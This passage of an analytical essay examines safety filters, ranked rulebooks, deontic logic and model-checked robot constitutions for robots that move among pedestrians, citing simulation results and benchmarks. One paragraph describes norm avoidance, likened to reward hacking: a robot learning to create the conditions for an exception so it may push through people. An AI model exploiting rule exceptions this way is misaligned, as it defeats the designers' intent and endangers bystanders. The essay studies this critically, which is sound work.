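The optimiser, however, treats the clearance as a soft constraint. A slack term lets it reduce the required distance in exchange for a penalty, so that it can still find a solution when the starting path is already too close to someone. Because the slack applies to the squared distance, a slack of 0.1 m² lowers the minimum from 0.65 m to √(0.65² − 0.1) = 0.57 m, which leaves 7 cm between the bodies, and a slack of about 0.17 m² allows them to touch.

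SoGuDiff enforces its fixed prohibition in a check after the optimiser has run. The software accepts a path only if the largest slack and the deviation from the selected path are both below fixed thresholds, and otherwise commands a controlled stop. The slack threshold is low enough that the bodies in an accepted plan never overlap. An inspector who read only the optimiser's clearance constraint would miss this check.

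The check applies only to the plan and assumes that pedestrians keep walking at a constant velocity. Schaible and colleagues state that the projection layer "offers no safety guarantees". At its top speed of 1 m/s and maximum braking of 1.5 m/s², the robot needs 0.33 m to stop, more than twice the clearance in its plans. If someone changes direction at the last moment, the robot may brake and still hit them, though at a lower speed.

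The researchers compared SoGuDiff with ten planners whose behaviour is fixed, in 500 simulated scenes with up to ten pedestrians who ignored the robot. The table shows SoGuDiff in its neutral style and four of the ten planners.

| Planner | Reached goal | Ran out of time | Collided | Average time | Time within 1.2 m of someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoGuDiff, neutral style | 99% | 1% | 0% | 10.2 s | 6.7% |
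| ORCA, a hand-written avoidance rule | 98% | 0% | 2% | 10.8 s | 11.3% |
| CADRL, trained by reinforcement learning | 97% | 2% | 1% | 11.2 s | 4.8% |
| SICNav, an optimiser with explicit safety constraints | 96% | 0% | 4% | 10.3 s | 12.6% |
| Social force model, based on virtual repulsion | 84% | 1% | 15% | 11.1 s | 11.3% |

In its neutral style, SoGuDiff was the fastest, but CADRL and three other learned planners spent less time close to people. When the researchers varied SoGuDiff's distance setting, for every competitor there was some setting at which SoGuDiff was both faster and less intrusive. This is encouraging, but the researchers retrained the learned competitors themselves, and three of them had to learn on a simulated robot that could move sideways and then drive one that couldn't. By the rule of three, even zero collisions in 500 scenes is consistent with a true collision rate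 of up to 0.6%.

In a second set of 500 scenes, covering situations such as corridors and head-on encounters, no setting of a single style caused a collision. The average distance to the nearest pedestrian ranged from 2.27 m at the boldest distance setting to 3.28 m at the most cautious. The operator could therefore adjust the robot's social behavior considerably without changing the clearance limit.

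The researchers also removed the projection step and instead limited the planned motion to what the robot could do. Successful runs fell from 96% to 70%, timeouts rose from 4% to 26%, and collisions rose from 0% to 4%. Most of the added failures were timeouts. The diffusion model had generated paths that the robot couldn't follow, so the projection step's main contribution in this test was to make them drivable. The test removed both the clearance constraint and the path tracking, so it can't show how many collisions the constraint alone prevented.

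### A filter that treats people differently from furniture

In SoGuDiff, the social behaviour comes from the planner, and the clearance limit is the same for a person and a pillar. *Safe-SAGE* (Yang, Bena and colleagues, 2026) puts some of the social behaviour into the filter. The paper argues that a hospital robot may graze a wall but should keep well clear of a patient, and that a filter that treats the two alike must either keep the robot too far from walls or let it get too close to patients.

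The robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2, combines laser and camera data into a map of the surrounding 5 m by 5 m area, in which a recognition network labels the people. From this map the software computes a safety function, which is zero at every surface and positive in free space, and a field of arrows that point away from obstacles. The arrows have a strength of 1.7 near people and 0.5 near objects. Right next to a surface, and for the same value of the safety function, the robot may therefore approach an object 3.4 times as fast as it may approach a person. A second component of the field runs around each obstacle and steers the robot to pass it on the customary side.

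In one test, a person followed the robot into a dead end until three walls and the person enclosed it. With equal strengths, the robot settled almost exactly in the middle of the remaining space. With the unequal strengths, it settled 0.32 m further from the person than the middle. The robot also walked through a hallway and a crowded cafeteria, but these were demonstrations with no count of encounters.

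In *Safe-SAGE*, the ban on collision is fixed, but the extra margin for people is only as reliable as the learned network that recognizes them. The engineers set the strengths by hand, and nothing the robot learns can change them. The boundary is also the same for people and objects, since the safety function is zero at the surface of a person and of a chair alike. If the network mistakes someone crouching for a box, the filter still forbids the robot to drive into them but allows a much faster approach. A cautious designer could instead treat everything as a person until the network has identified it as furniture.

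Yang and colleagues leave a "principled or learned" choice of the strengths to future work. If a later version learned them from ratings, the margin around people would no longer be a fixed rule. The strengths are also hard to inspect, because a strength of 1.7 is not a distance and nobody can tell from it how close the robot will come. Including the passing side in the filter also means that an operator who moves the robot to a country with the opposite custom has to change the filter and test it again.

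Their proof covers a robot that keeps a fixed heading. The proof has a gap when the robot turns, and they suggest two remedies. They also write that map errors are the practical limit on safety.

### Errors in perception

A filter computes its limits from measured positions. If the laser or camera places a person 0.3 m further away than they are, a filter with a minimum distance of 0.5 m will let the robot come within 0.2 m of them, and an error of 0.5 m will allow contact.

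Two results from Van Der Meer and colleagues show that collision avoidance depends on the quality of the planner's input. SARL*, an older planner that discards actions leading to collisions with obstacles, still hit obstacles in 23.2% of runs with noisy data. In another set of scenes, the obstacles were simulated people standing still, and the perception software sometimes failed to recognise them. Two planners that relied on the software's list of people hit them in 20% and 36% of runs. The researchers' own planner, which also received the laser distances directly, hit none. A filter should likewise use raw distances as well as the list of recognised people, so that the limit still applies when the software misses someone.

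Even with perfect perception, a filter can leave many runs unsafe. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter for robot arms that used an exact simulator to look ahead. The filter raised the share of safe runs in all eight comparisons, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one comparison, the share rose from 40.4% to 63.4%, so more than a third of the runs remained unsafe. The filter made 122 unsafe runs safe in that comparison, but it also made 7 safe runs unsafe, because any correction takes the robot off its planned path.

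### When no permitted action is left

Suppose two people walk towards a robot at 0.5 m/s, one from the front and one from behind, and α and m are as before. When both are 1.0 m away, the person in front limits the robot's forward speed to zero and the person behind limits its backward speed to zero, so it can only stand still. When both are 0.9 m away, no speed satisfies the rules for both people, because the robot would have to reverse at 0.1 m/s for the person in front and drive forward at 0.1 m/s for the person behind.

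The filter has to output something even when no available action satisfies the constraint. Gadipudi and colleagues encountered this problem in simulated robots with momentum, because a robot coasting towards an obstacle may be unable to brake hard enough. They added slack to the constraint, as in SoGuDiff, so the software could always compute an answer. Unless a separate check follows, this makes the constraint soft in the situations where a hard one would matter most.

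*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses a learned fallback instead. Its filter looks for the action closest to the planner's command that a learned safety model certifies as safe. If it finds none, a learned policy takes over. This may work well, but because both the check and the fallback are learned, the system has a safety filter but no fixed prohibition in the sense used here. A buyer should therefore ask what the filter contains.

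When a wheeled robot can't keep the minimum clearance from two people at once, it usually brakes and stands still, which preserves passive safety even though the clearance will be broken. A barrier function can't determine which person the robot should come closer to, because that requires a ranking of rules.

### Motion that people find rude

A projecting filter changes the planner's command as little as possible. Around people this can look inconsiderate, because the smallest correction still lets the robot come as close as the rule permits. A robot with a careless planner and a good filter heads straight for an oncoming person, slows down late and stops at the minimum distance, whereas a considerate pedestrian would shift to one side several metres ahead.

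Replacing a planner's forbidden command with the nearest permitted one can leave the robot stuck. If the planner keeps commanding "straight ahead" towards someone standing in the way, the nearest permitted command is always the same direction at a lower speed, and the robot ends up motionless in front of them. To prevent such deadlocks, Gadipudi and colleagues added a sideways component to the controller that guides training.

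The motion can also become jerky. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a planner unaware of its filter repeatedly attempted unsafe actions. On a pavement, such a robot would repeatedly lurch forward and brake. The strength of this effect depends on the method. When Van Der Meer and colleagues removed forbidden actions in advance, the jerk in the robot's forward motion rose by about a third, from 0.76 to 1.04 m/s³, but its turning became smoother. The robot collided with obstacles less often, but it also spent slightly less of its route more than 0.5 m away from people (85.0% compared with 87.6%).

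The remedy is to make interventions rare by training the planner to keep a larger distance than the filter requires. People then normally experience the learned norm, and the fixed limit acts only when that norm fails.

### Planners that depend on the filter

A filter that is active during training prevents collisions, but it also hides the consequences of bad commands. If the planner commands 1.2 m/s towards a person and the filter reduces this to 0.7 m/s, the training software records no bad outcome. Commands of 0.7, 1.2 and 2 m/s all produce the same motion and reward, so the planner does not learn to prefer 0.7 m/s.

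Gadipudi and colleagues measured the effect with three simulated robots that had to cross one another's paths among four obstacles. After training with a filter by a standard method, the robots collided in 98.3% of runs once the researchers switched the filter off. Learning only from the corrected commands reduced this to 8.0%. When the planner also learned to imitate the filter in artificial near-collisions, it had no collisions in 300 runs, but with 16 robots instead of 3 it collided in 7% of runs. Pedestrians are less predictable than these robots, so even this planner would need its filter on a pavement.

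Researchers disagree about whether a planner's dependence on its safety filter matters. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a planner "may grow dependent on the safety filter" but describes this as harmless as long as the filter stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a planner trained behind a filter can become as good as any safe planner, provided that the filter prevents every violation, intervenes no more than necessary and remains in place after training. *FAITH* (2026) also keeps safety out of the reward, so that safety doesn't compete with the task, and trains the planner through the filter so that the planner adapts to the interventions.

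The proof is valid under its assumptions, but a filter on a public robot doesn't prevent every violation. It fails when someone is hidden behind a pushchair or when the brakes slip on wet leaves. A planner that has learned some caution of its own may still slow down in such cases, while one that has always relied on the filter may drive on at full speed. Manufacturers can easily check for this reliance by switching the filter off in simulation and counting how often the planner hits someone.

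## Ranking rules and handling unavoidable violations

When a filter finds no permitted action, it usually brakes the robot, but standing still can also break a rule. For example, the delivery robot that met a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement can squeeze past with 0.3 m less clearance than its rule requires, stand still and leave the wheelchair user to pass through a gap beside the traffic, or reverse to a wider spot and lose 60 seconds.

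Designers can settle such conflicts with weighted penalties or with a priority order. With weighted penalties, every rule is a soft constraint and the robot takes the option with the lowest total penalty. With a priority order, a lower rule matters only when choosing between actions that do equally well on every higher rule. Suppose one designer ranks the rules, from highest to lowest, as no contact, no blocking, clearance and punctuality. Another sets a penalty of 4 for lost clearance, 5 for blocking and 1 for every 10 seconds of delay.

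| Option | Contact | Blocking | Clearance | Delay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | No | No | 0.3 m short | None | 4 |
| Stand still | No | Yes | Kept | Ignored here | 5 |
| Reverse | No | No | Kept | 60 s | 6 |

The robot with ranked rules reverses. No option involves contact, so the top rule eliminates none of them. The blocking rule then eliminates standing still, and the clearance rule eliminates squeezing past. The robot with numerical penalties squeezes past, because that option has a penalty of 4 and the other two have penalties of 5 and 6.

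This assumes that the safety filter allows the robot to squeeze past. If the filter still enforces the 0.5 m clearance, the robot that uses costs stands in the way, because a cost of 5 is lower than 6. An engineer who wants clearance to yield to other rules has to move it from the filter to the planner and leave only a tighter limit in the filter to prevent contact.

### What designers can overlook

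The penalties imply trade-offs between rules that nobody chose. If losing clearance carries a penalty of 4 and each 10 seconds of delay carries a penalty of 1, the robot would reverse to keep clearance if that took 30 seconds but not if it took 60. If the operator later halves the delay penalty to relax the delivery schedule, the penalty for a 60-second reversal falls to 3, and the robot unintentionally starts giving way to wheelchair users. Fifteen rules have 105 such trade-offs between pairs.

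A priority order doesn't need weights for trading one rule against another, but it can let a small difference on a high rule outweigh any difference on lower ones. A robot using such an order would reverse for ten minutes to avoid being 1 cm short of the required clearance. The problem is worse at the top of the ranking, where the robot compares risks of contact. If it estimates this risk at 1 in 10,000 for squeezing past, 1 in 20,000 for reversing and 1 in 100,000 for standing still, it will stand in the wheelchair user's way, because standing still has the lowest risk and the lower rules only break ties.

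Under both methods, the robot's choice depends on how the rules are defined. If "blocking" means leaving too little room for a wheelchair, a robot that stands still isn't blocking anyone, because the 0.9 m it leaves free is wider than the 0.7 m wheelchair. If the clearance rule also applies only while the robot moves, standing still breaks only the punctuality rule, and probably delays the robot less than reversing would. The robot with the considerate ranking would then wait by the wall while the wheelchair user edges past along the kerb.

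### Rulebooks

The best-known formal version of a priority order comes from nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) defines a rule as a function that assigns each possible outcome a non-negative number. Zero means full compliance, and a higher number means a worse violation. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority.

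Rulebooks don't exclude any outcome as infeasible. Even when every option is bad, the car must choose the least bad one, so each rule must measure how badly an action breaks it. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A 35 kg robot carries 39 joules of kinetic energy at 1.5 m/s and 1.6 joules at 0.3 m/s. A rule that recorded only whether the robot hit someone would score both impacts the same, so it would not favor braking before an unavoidable collision.

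An outcome x is at least as good as an outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which x does better. The designer doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. For example, suppose contact ranks above everything else and punctuality below everything else, but blocking and clearance are not ranked against each other. Reversing is still the best option, because it does worse than the other options only on punctuality, and each of them does worse on a higher-ranked rule. The ranking between blocking and clearance matters only if the robot can't reverse, for example because someone is walking close behind.

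Rulebooks can also combine fixed prohibitions with learned norms. Censi and colleagues propose learning the minimum clearance from data, so that a car adapts to local driving culture, while keeping hand-written safety rules at the top of the ranking. They claim that even maliciously chosen data could not then compromise safety. This holds for the ranking, since no learned clearance can make a predicted collision rank above a predicted near miss. But clearance also provides a margin for prediction errors. If bad data shrink it from 0.5 m to 5 cm, the contact rule stays at the top, but a small mistake about where someone is walking will lead to contact.

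In one experiment, the planner of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s received false data showing that two vehicles had appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When collisions that were the car's fault ranked as worse than those others caused, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. The second ranking reduces the manufacturer's liability but makes the impact harder. A similar ranking for pavement robots would be hard to justify to the person who gets hit.

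nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of driving in Massachusetts or Singapore, down to "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. They wanted public regulation to set the priorities that concern safety and liability.

### How much risk counts as none

A robot needs some tolerance for tiny risks, or the contact rule will determine every decision. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) therefore gives each rule a risk measure and a threshold. Risks at or below the threshold count as equally acceptable. With a threshold of 1 in 5,000 for contact, all three options on the narrow pavement satisfy the top rule, so the lower rules determine the choice and the robot reverses.

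The choice of risk measure can change the result as much as the ranking of the rules does. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car drives at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. If it drives on, there is a 0.1% chance that someone steps into the road. If it slows gently, the chance rises to 1% because some pedestrians think it is yielding, but the impact would be slower. Slowing is almost eight times as risky as driving on when risk is measured by the average squared impact speed, but less risky when it is measured by the worst case.

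The car could also brake to a stop or move 1 m out of its lane, and either would rule out a collision. Although collision avoidance is the top rule throughout, the car will drive on at full speed if its designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, and will stop or leave its lane only if the designer sets a lower threshold. The ban on collisions is still a fixed prohibition, because learning can't change the threshold, but it is no longer absolute. Anyone who inspects a ranking with "no contact" at the top should ask what chance of a collision it accepts.

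Finding the best action under such a rulebook takes a lot of computation. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents an algorithm that works through the rules from highest priority to lowest and discards regions that can't contain a best policy. It can stop at any time with a proven limit on how far its answer is from the best. The tests used an artificial problem with a known solution and a simulated merge onto a motorway.

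### Large weights as a substitute for a ranking

A strict ranking usually requires a separate optimisation for each level, which takes time. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a single optimisation in which the penalties for violating safety, traffic, comfort and efficiency rules differ by orders of magnitude. The controller replans ten times a second, and a typical calculation takes 28 milliseconds.

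Hajieghrary and colleagues state that this only biases the controller towards the priority order, since a large enough gain on a lower-priority rule can still outweigh a loss on a higher one. Even collision avoidance is a soft constraint. The only hard limits are on the vehicle's acceleration, steering and speed.

Small violations add especially little penalty because the penalty grows with the square of the violation. Suppose a robot's penalty for lost clearance is 1,000 times the square of the missing distance in metres, and every 10 seconds of delay adds a penalty of 1. Being 0.3 m short adds 90, the same as 15 minutes of delay. Being 1 cm short adds 0.1, the same as one second. The robot would rarely squeeze past a wheelchair, but it would routinely pass people a centimetre or two closer than the rule allows.

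The researchers tested the controller in 150 simulated scenarios based on recorded traffic. Across sixteen safety and traffic rules, it complied on average almost exactly as often as the recorded human drivers. However, it complied less often than they did with speed limits (by 2.3 percentage points) and with the rule against driving on unsuitable surfaces (by 2.9 points). The controller also records at every step how far it violated each rule, which would help an investigator after an accident.

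The ranking of rules may also need to change with the robot's task. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for self-driving cars, lets progress rank above rules such as keeping to one side of the road when the vehicle is an ambulance on duty. For a robot carrying a defibrillator, arriving on time could likewise rank above clearance, though the contact rule would still rank highest.

### Exceptions to a rule

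A defeasible rule has stated exceptions, as in "do not touch people, unless someone offers a hand for a handshake". *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a system by Manas and Paschke in which the rule "do not cross a solid line" has an exception for cautiously passing a stalled vehicle. Monitoring software can then distinguish a justified crossing from an ordinary violation.

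*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses defeasible deontic logic for this kind of rule. In this logic, strict rules hold without exception, while defeasible rules hold unless there is evidence to the contrary. A defeater can block a defeasible rule's conclusion but can't establish one of its own. For example, cars must not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. The software must also encode that turning right counts as proceeding, or it won't treat the permission as an exception to the ban.

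A contact ban could have the same structure. A strict rule would define touching a wheelchair as touching its user. A defeasible rule would forbid touching people, and a defeater would lift the ban on touching an offered hand while the robot's base is stationary. A similar definition would determine whether Qolo's two contacts with a shopping trolley counted as touching a person.

### What to do after breaking a rule

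A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only once someone has broken another rule. For a public robot that must not touch anyone, the most important one might be to stop, release the person and call for help if it does touch someone. A working rule of this kind would have ended the hug in Xi'an sooner and stopped the Shaanxi robot's routine once it had hit the boy.

Programmers can easily confuse such obligations with exceptions. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) explains the difference with a standard puzzle about a cottage. The cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea may have a fence. This exception makes a fence of any colour acceptable at the seaside. Elsewhere, a white fence is still a violation, but a less serious one than a fence of another colour.

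The rule "contact is allowed if the robot then lets go" would permit any contact that ends promptly, so a robot could push through a queue and release each person in turn. A contrary-to-duty obligation would instead prohibit contact and require the robot to let go if contact occurs. Every push would still count as a violation, which the operator could find in the log.

Standard deontic logic, the best-known formal logic of obligation, handles these cases badly. Since a white fence is a fence, a duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the ban on fences. For the same reason, a duty to touch gently would imply a duty to touch. Worse, two contradictory duties make everything obligatory. Hatschka and colleagues avoid this by giving each rule a level and a weight. Their software minimises violations at the highest level first and adds up weights only within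 a level. A robot's designer could put contact on its own level and weigh blocking against clearance on the level below.

Engineers need to specify "stop, release and call for help" as carefully as the ban itself. A humanoid whose motors lock during a hug has stopped but hasn't released the person, so "stop" should mean that the robot stops driving and pressing while it opens its arms. Someone who has grabbed the robot for support might fall if it pulls away. Engineers can test this behaviour directly by pushing a dummy into the robot's arms.

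### Suspending norms at a cost

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, studied norm conflicts in which the robot can't predict with certainty what will happen next. They wrote each norm as a formula about what must hold over time, such as "all rooms are always clean", and gave it a weight. At every step, the robot can keep or suspend each norm, and suspending one adds a penalty equal to its weight. The software looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected total penalty, counting each step 1% less than the one before.

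The method was tested on a simulated vacuum robot that shared two rooms with a person. The weights were 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting someone who is talking, 200 for avoiding damage to the robot, and 40,000 for avoiding injury to people.

In one scenario, the robot found a puddle that would damage it but would evaporate in three steps. Waiting carried a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97, far less than the 200 for damage, so the robot waited. In another, it found broken glass. The person had a 12.5% chance of walking in at each step, so ignoring the glass for even one step carried an expected penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. The penalty for vacuuming up the glass was 200, so the robot did that and accepted the damage.

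In the last scenario, the robot could warn the person, who was probably on the phone. The expected penalty for interrupting was 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor forever added 100, because a penalty of 1 per step, discounted by a factor of 0.99 each step, sums to 1/(1 − 0.99). The total of 103.96 was below 200, so the robot warned the person and never cleaned up the glass.

This result depends on the discount. If the robot weighted each step only 0.5% less than the one before, the penalty for leaving the glass would be 200 and the total would be almost 204, so it would vacuum up the glass instead. The large weight on injury also offers less protection than it seems to, because a room that stays dirty forever carries the same penalty as a 0.25% risk of injuring someone, a trade-off few designers would choose deliberately.

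Kasenberg and Scheutz call their discounting of future violations debatable. Their method also needs complete knowledge of how likely each event is, and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms. The method worked with four norms in two rooms, but a busy pavement would be much harder.

### The normative supervisor

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced a normative supervisor, a separate module that checks a learning agent's actions against written norms. At each step, it translates the current situation and the norms into defeasible deontic logic and runs a theorem prover. It then removes the actions that break a norm before the agent chooses, a form of action masking that uses logical proofs instead of calculated distances. If every action breaks a norm, the module scores the actions by how much of the norm system each one violates and leaves only the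 least bad ones.

The test domain was the video game Pac-Man, where the player collects pellets in a maze and can earn extra points by eating ghosts. A "vegan" Pac-Man must not eat any ghosts, while a "vegetarian" one may eat the orange ghost but not the blue one. In earlier work by other researchers, an agent that gave the vegan norm little weight ate around two ghosts per game. With the supervisor, Pac-Man ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games and won 91% of the games.

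Hatschka and colleagues later rebuilt the supervisor with their own method. The vegan Pac-Man ate 31 ghosts in 1,000 games, and the vegetarian one ate a single blue ghost, compared with about 10 before. But the vegetarian Pac-Man won 91% of its games, down from 94%, probably because it now avoids eating ghosts even when that means losing.

Neufeld then used the supervisor to punish forbidden actions during training instead of removing them. In a simplified Pac-Man game, the agent learned the same behaviour whether it added up weighted rewards or ranked compliance above the score, and the size of the punishment made no difference. The agent can obey the norm almost all the time in such a small game, so the choice between weighting and ranking has little effect. The choice matters more when the agent can't obey every rule.

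### Permitted steps towards a violation

Pac-Man still ate ghosts because a permitted move could leave him trapped between two of them, with eating one as his only option. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same problem on the road. A car starts to overtake a long truck where overtaking is legal, but there is a no-overtaking sign ahead. A planner that checks only a short distance ahead detects no violation until the car is too close to the sign to finish overtaking or drop back behind the truck.

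The delivery robot made this kind of mistake before it met the wheelchair user. If the narrow stretch is 20 m long, the robot needs 14 seconds to get through at 5 km/h, and a wheelchair user moving at 1 m/s covers 14 m in that time. To be sure of getting through alone, the robot has to see about 34 m ahead before it enters. A planner that plans 3 seconds ahead, like the one Hajieghrary and colleagues built for cars, looks only about 4 m ahead at this speed.

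One remedy is a fixed rule that the robot must not enter a stretch narrower than 1.8 m unless it can see the far end and nobody could reach that end before the robot gets out. Otherwise, the robot would wait at a wide spot, out of people's way. On a busy pavement the wait might be very long, so the operator may have to choose another route.

Agents can also learn to exploit exceptions. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Suppose a robot is allowed to touch people lightly when a crowd is barely moving. If pushing through saves time, the robot could learn to stop in a doorway until the crowd behind it slows down, so that the exception applies and it can push through.

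The thesis proposes a complete pipeline for agents that follow norms. A learning agent does whatever brings a reward, and software advisors act as its conscience, as Jiminy Cricket does for Pinocchio. The advisors represent parties such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. They exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. One argument can defeat a norm, and another can reinstate it. For example, a rule against stopping in a passage might stop applying because someone has fallen ahead, and apply again once a helper waves the robot on.

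Writing all these arguments by hand would be slow, so Alcaraz adds an algorithm that extracts them from data. The algorithm could then learn exceptions to a rule that people wrote. This would be risky for a contact ban, because a ban with learned exceptions is no longer a fixed prohibition.

### Tests outside simulation

These methods have had little testing in the physical world. Censi and colleagues write that nuTonomy used rulebooks on its self-driving cars, but their paper reports only paths planned for a research car and no encounters with pedestrians. Hajieghrary and colleagues tested their method in simulated traffic, as did Wongpiromsarn. Kasenberg and Scheutz used two simulated rooms, and Alcaraz used simulated taxi tasks. None of these works describes a trial in which a priority order or a normative supervisor steered a robot among pedestrians.

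In a simple first trial, volunteers, some of them in wheelchairs, could meet the robot in a staged narrow passage while the software logs which rule the robot breaks each time and by how much. The researchers could then ask the volunteers whether they would have broken the same rule.

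## Rules in ordinary language that a model reads

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language, such as "do not hand hot drinks to small children", that developers put into the prompt of a language or vision-language model. Programmers don't have to turn these rules into numbers or formulas, as they do before a robot can apply ranked or defeasible rules. The name comes from Constitutional AI, a method in which a chatbot checks its own answers against written principles.

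Before the robot acts, its software sends the model the rules, a photograph or description of the scene, and the proposed action, perhaps as the question "Should I hand this cup to the person in front of me?" The model answers yes or no, and the software permits or blocks the action.

If a safety filter uses a clearance limit, an engineer can work out in advance which readings will stop the robot. The hot-drink rule contains no number, so the model has to recognise the cup, guess that the contents are hot and decide who counts as a small child, and nobody can list beforehand the scenes it will get wrong. But a filter that relies on a laser scanner couldn't apply this rule, because the scanner can't tell coffee from water.

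### Rules drafted from photographs and injury reports

Much of the published work comes from Google DeepMind. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had models write the rules as well as apply them. They used text and image generators to turn real visual scenes and hospital injury reports into situations a robot should avoid. The resulting ASIMOV benchmark contains about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions.

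A model then drafts a rule to prevent each undesirable situation. In an invented example, a photograph of a station café becomes a scene in which a toddler reaches for the tray a robot is carrying, and the rule is "keep hot food out of children's reach". A list with one rule per scene would be long and repetitive, so a model merges the rules into a shorter list of more general rules. Because general rules give bad results in unusual cases, a model rewrites them in the last step, automatic amendment, to add the missing nuances.

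The researchers check the result by comparing the model's verdicts with human judgements of whether an action is desirable in its situation. They call the share of matching verdicts "alignment", though "agreement" describes it better.

### What 80.6% agreement means for a prohibition

Sermanet and colleagues report that agreement for one generated constitution rose from 68.7% to 80.6% after amendment. Both figures are averages of two test modes. Agreement rose from 79.1% to 86.7% in normal mode and from 58.4% to 74.6% in an adversarial mode, where the prompt is designed to mislead the model.

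With no constitution, the model agreed with people in 83.6% of cases in normal mode. The first version of the constitution lowered agreement by 4.5 percentage points from that baseline. The amended version raised it by 3.1 points, but was 33,776 characters long instead of 2,990. Most of the model's knowledge of what people find acceptable evidently comes from its training, and the written rules slightly increase or decrease its agreement with people. The larger gain in adversarial mode suggests that detailed rules are more useful against manipulation.

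Even in normal mode, the model with the amended rules disagreed with people in 13.3% of cases. Suppose a robot uses such a model to check 1,000 actions a day, 10 of which involve contact that people would forbid. If the model is equally likely to misjudge forbidden and harmless actions, it will permit one or two of the forbidden contacts and block about 130 harmless actions. At the adversarial error rate, it would permit two or three forbidden contacts. These estimates may overstate the errors, since everyday scenes are probably easier than those in the benchmark, but even a 1% failure rate would make a prohibition weak.

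A single figure for how often a model agrees with people also combines two errors with very different consequences, permitting what people forbid and blocking what they accept. If a tenth of the test cases were forbidden contacts, a model that permitted everything would agree with people 90% of the time. An operator choosing a model to apply a contact ban needs to know the rate of each error separately.

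### Amending a rule about touch

The following invented amendments concern a humanoid robot that guides passengers through a railway station. Each version fixes a failure in the previous one.

| Version of the rule | Case it settles | Case it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Do not touch people. | The robot doesn't hug strangers | A blind passenger asks to hold the robot's arm, and it refuses |
| Do not touch people unless they ask you to. | The blind passenger gets an arm | A teenager asks the robot to shove him, for a video |
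| ... and the touch cannot hurt them. | The robot refuses to shove him | A four-year-old asks to hold hands, and the robot leads her away from her father |
| ... and, for a child, a parent agrees. | The robot waits for the father | A stranger says that he is the father |
| ... If you cannot confirm who the parent is, do not touch the child. | The stranger's claim has no effect | A lost child at the platform edge grips the robot's hand, and it pulls away |

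Each amendment is reasonable, and most people would probably prefer the last version to the first. But the first version only required the model to recognise a person, while the last also requires it to judge who made the request, whether the touch could hurt, whether the person is a child and whether the adult is a parent. If the model gets each of these four judgements right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all four right only 81% of the time.

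The table also shows why a high score after amendment can mislead. An amendment removes a failure that a person or model has already thought of. If the test cases resemble the ones that prompted the amendments, the score will rise even when the new exceptions cause problems in other situations. A fairer test would use new cases written by people trying to exploit the exceptions.

### Recognising a hazard and obeying a rule

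Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, introduced a successor, ASIMOV-2.0. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images, each paired with a constraint on what the robot may do. In one scenario, based on a real injury report, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to identify the most likely injury, estimate its severity and predict what would change if the robot told the grandmother.

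The best argument for rules in ordinary language is that they can cover hazards that no limit on distance, speed or force would detect, such as a pill in a child's mouth. Engineers could never list every such hazard, but models trained on human writing can already recognize many of them. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 correctly named the likely injury in an average of 92.3% of written scenarios.

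The models were worse at the judgements a robot needs to make before it acts. The top models scored 74% on judging how a proposed action would affect the risk, and 66% on judging the likely severity of injury after that action. Accuracy was also lower on video than on text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. The video results are more relevant to robots, which see through cameras.

The image test comes closest to testing a prohibition. The prompt states a limit, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and the model has to point to the objects that the robot may handle. Jindal and colleagues count a violation if any point lands on a forbidden object. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%, even though the prompt stated the rule. The models had difficulty identifying which objects the rule covered, and a model applying the station's contact rule would have the same difficulty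 telling a parent from a stranger.

Training can reduce violations. After further training that included only 200 images with constraints, a Gemini Robotics model had a lower violation rate than any of the major models in the comparison. All of these models date from September 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

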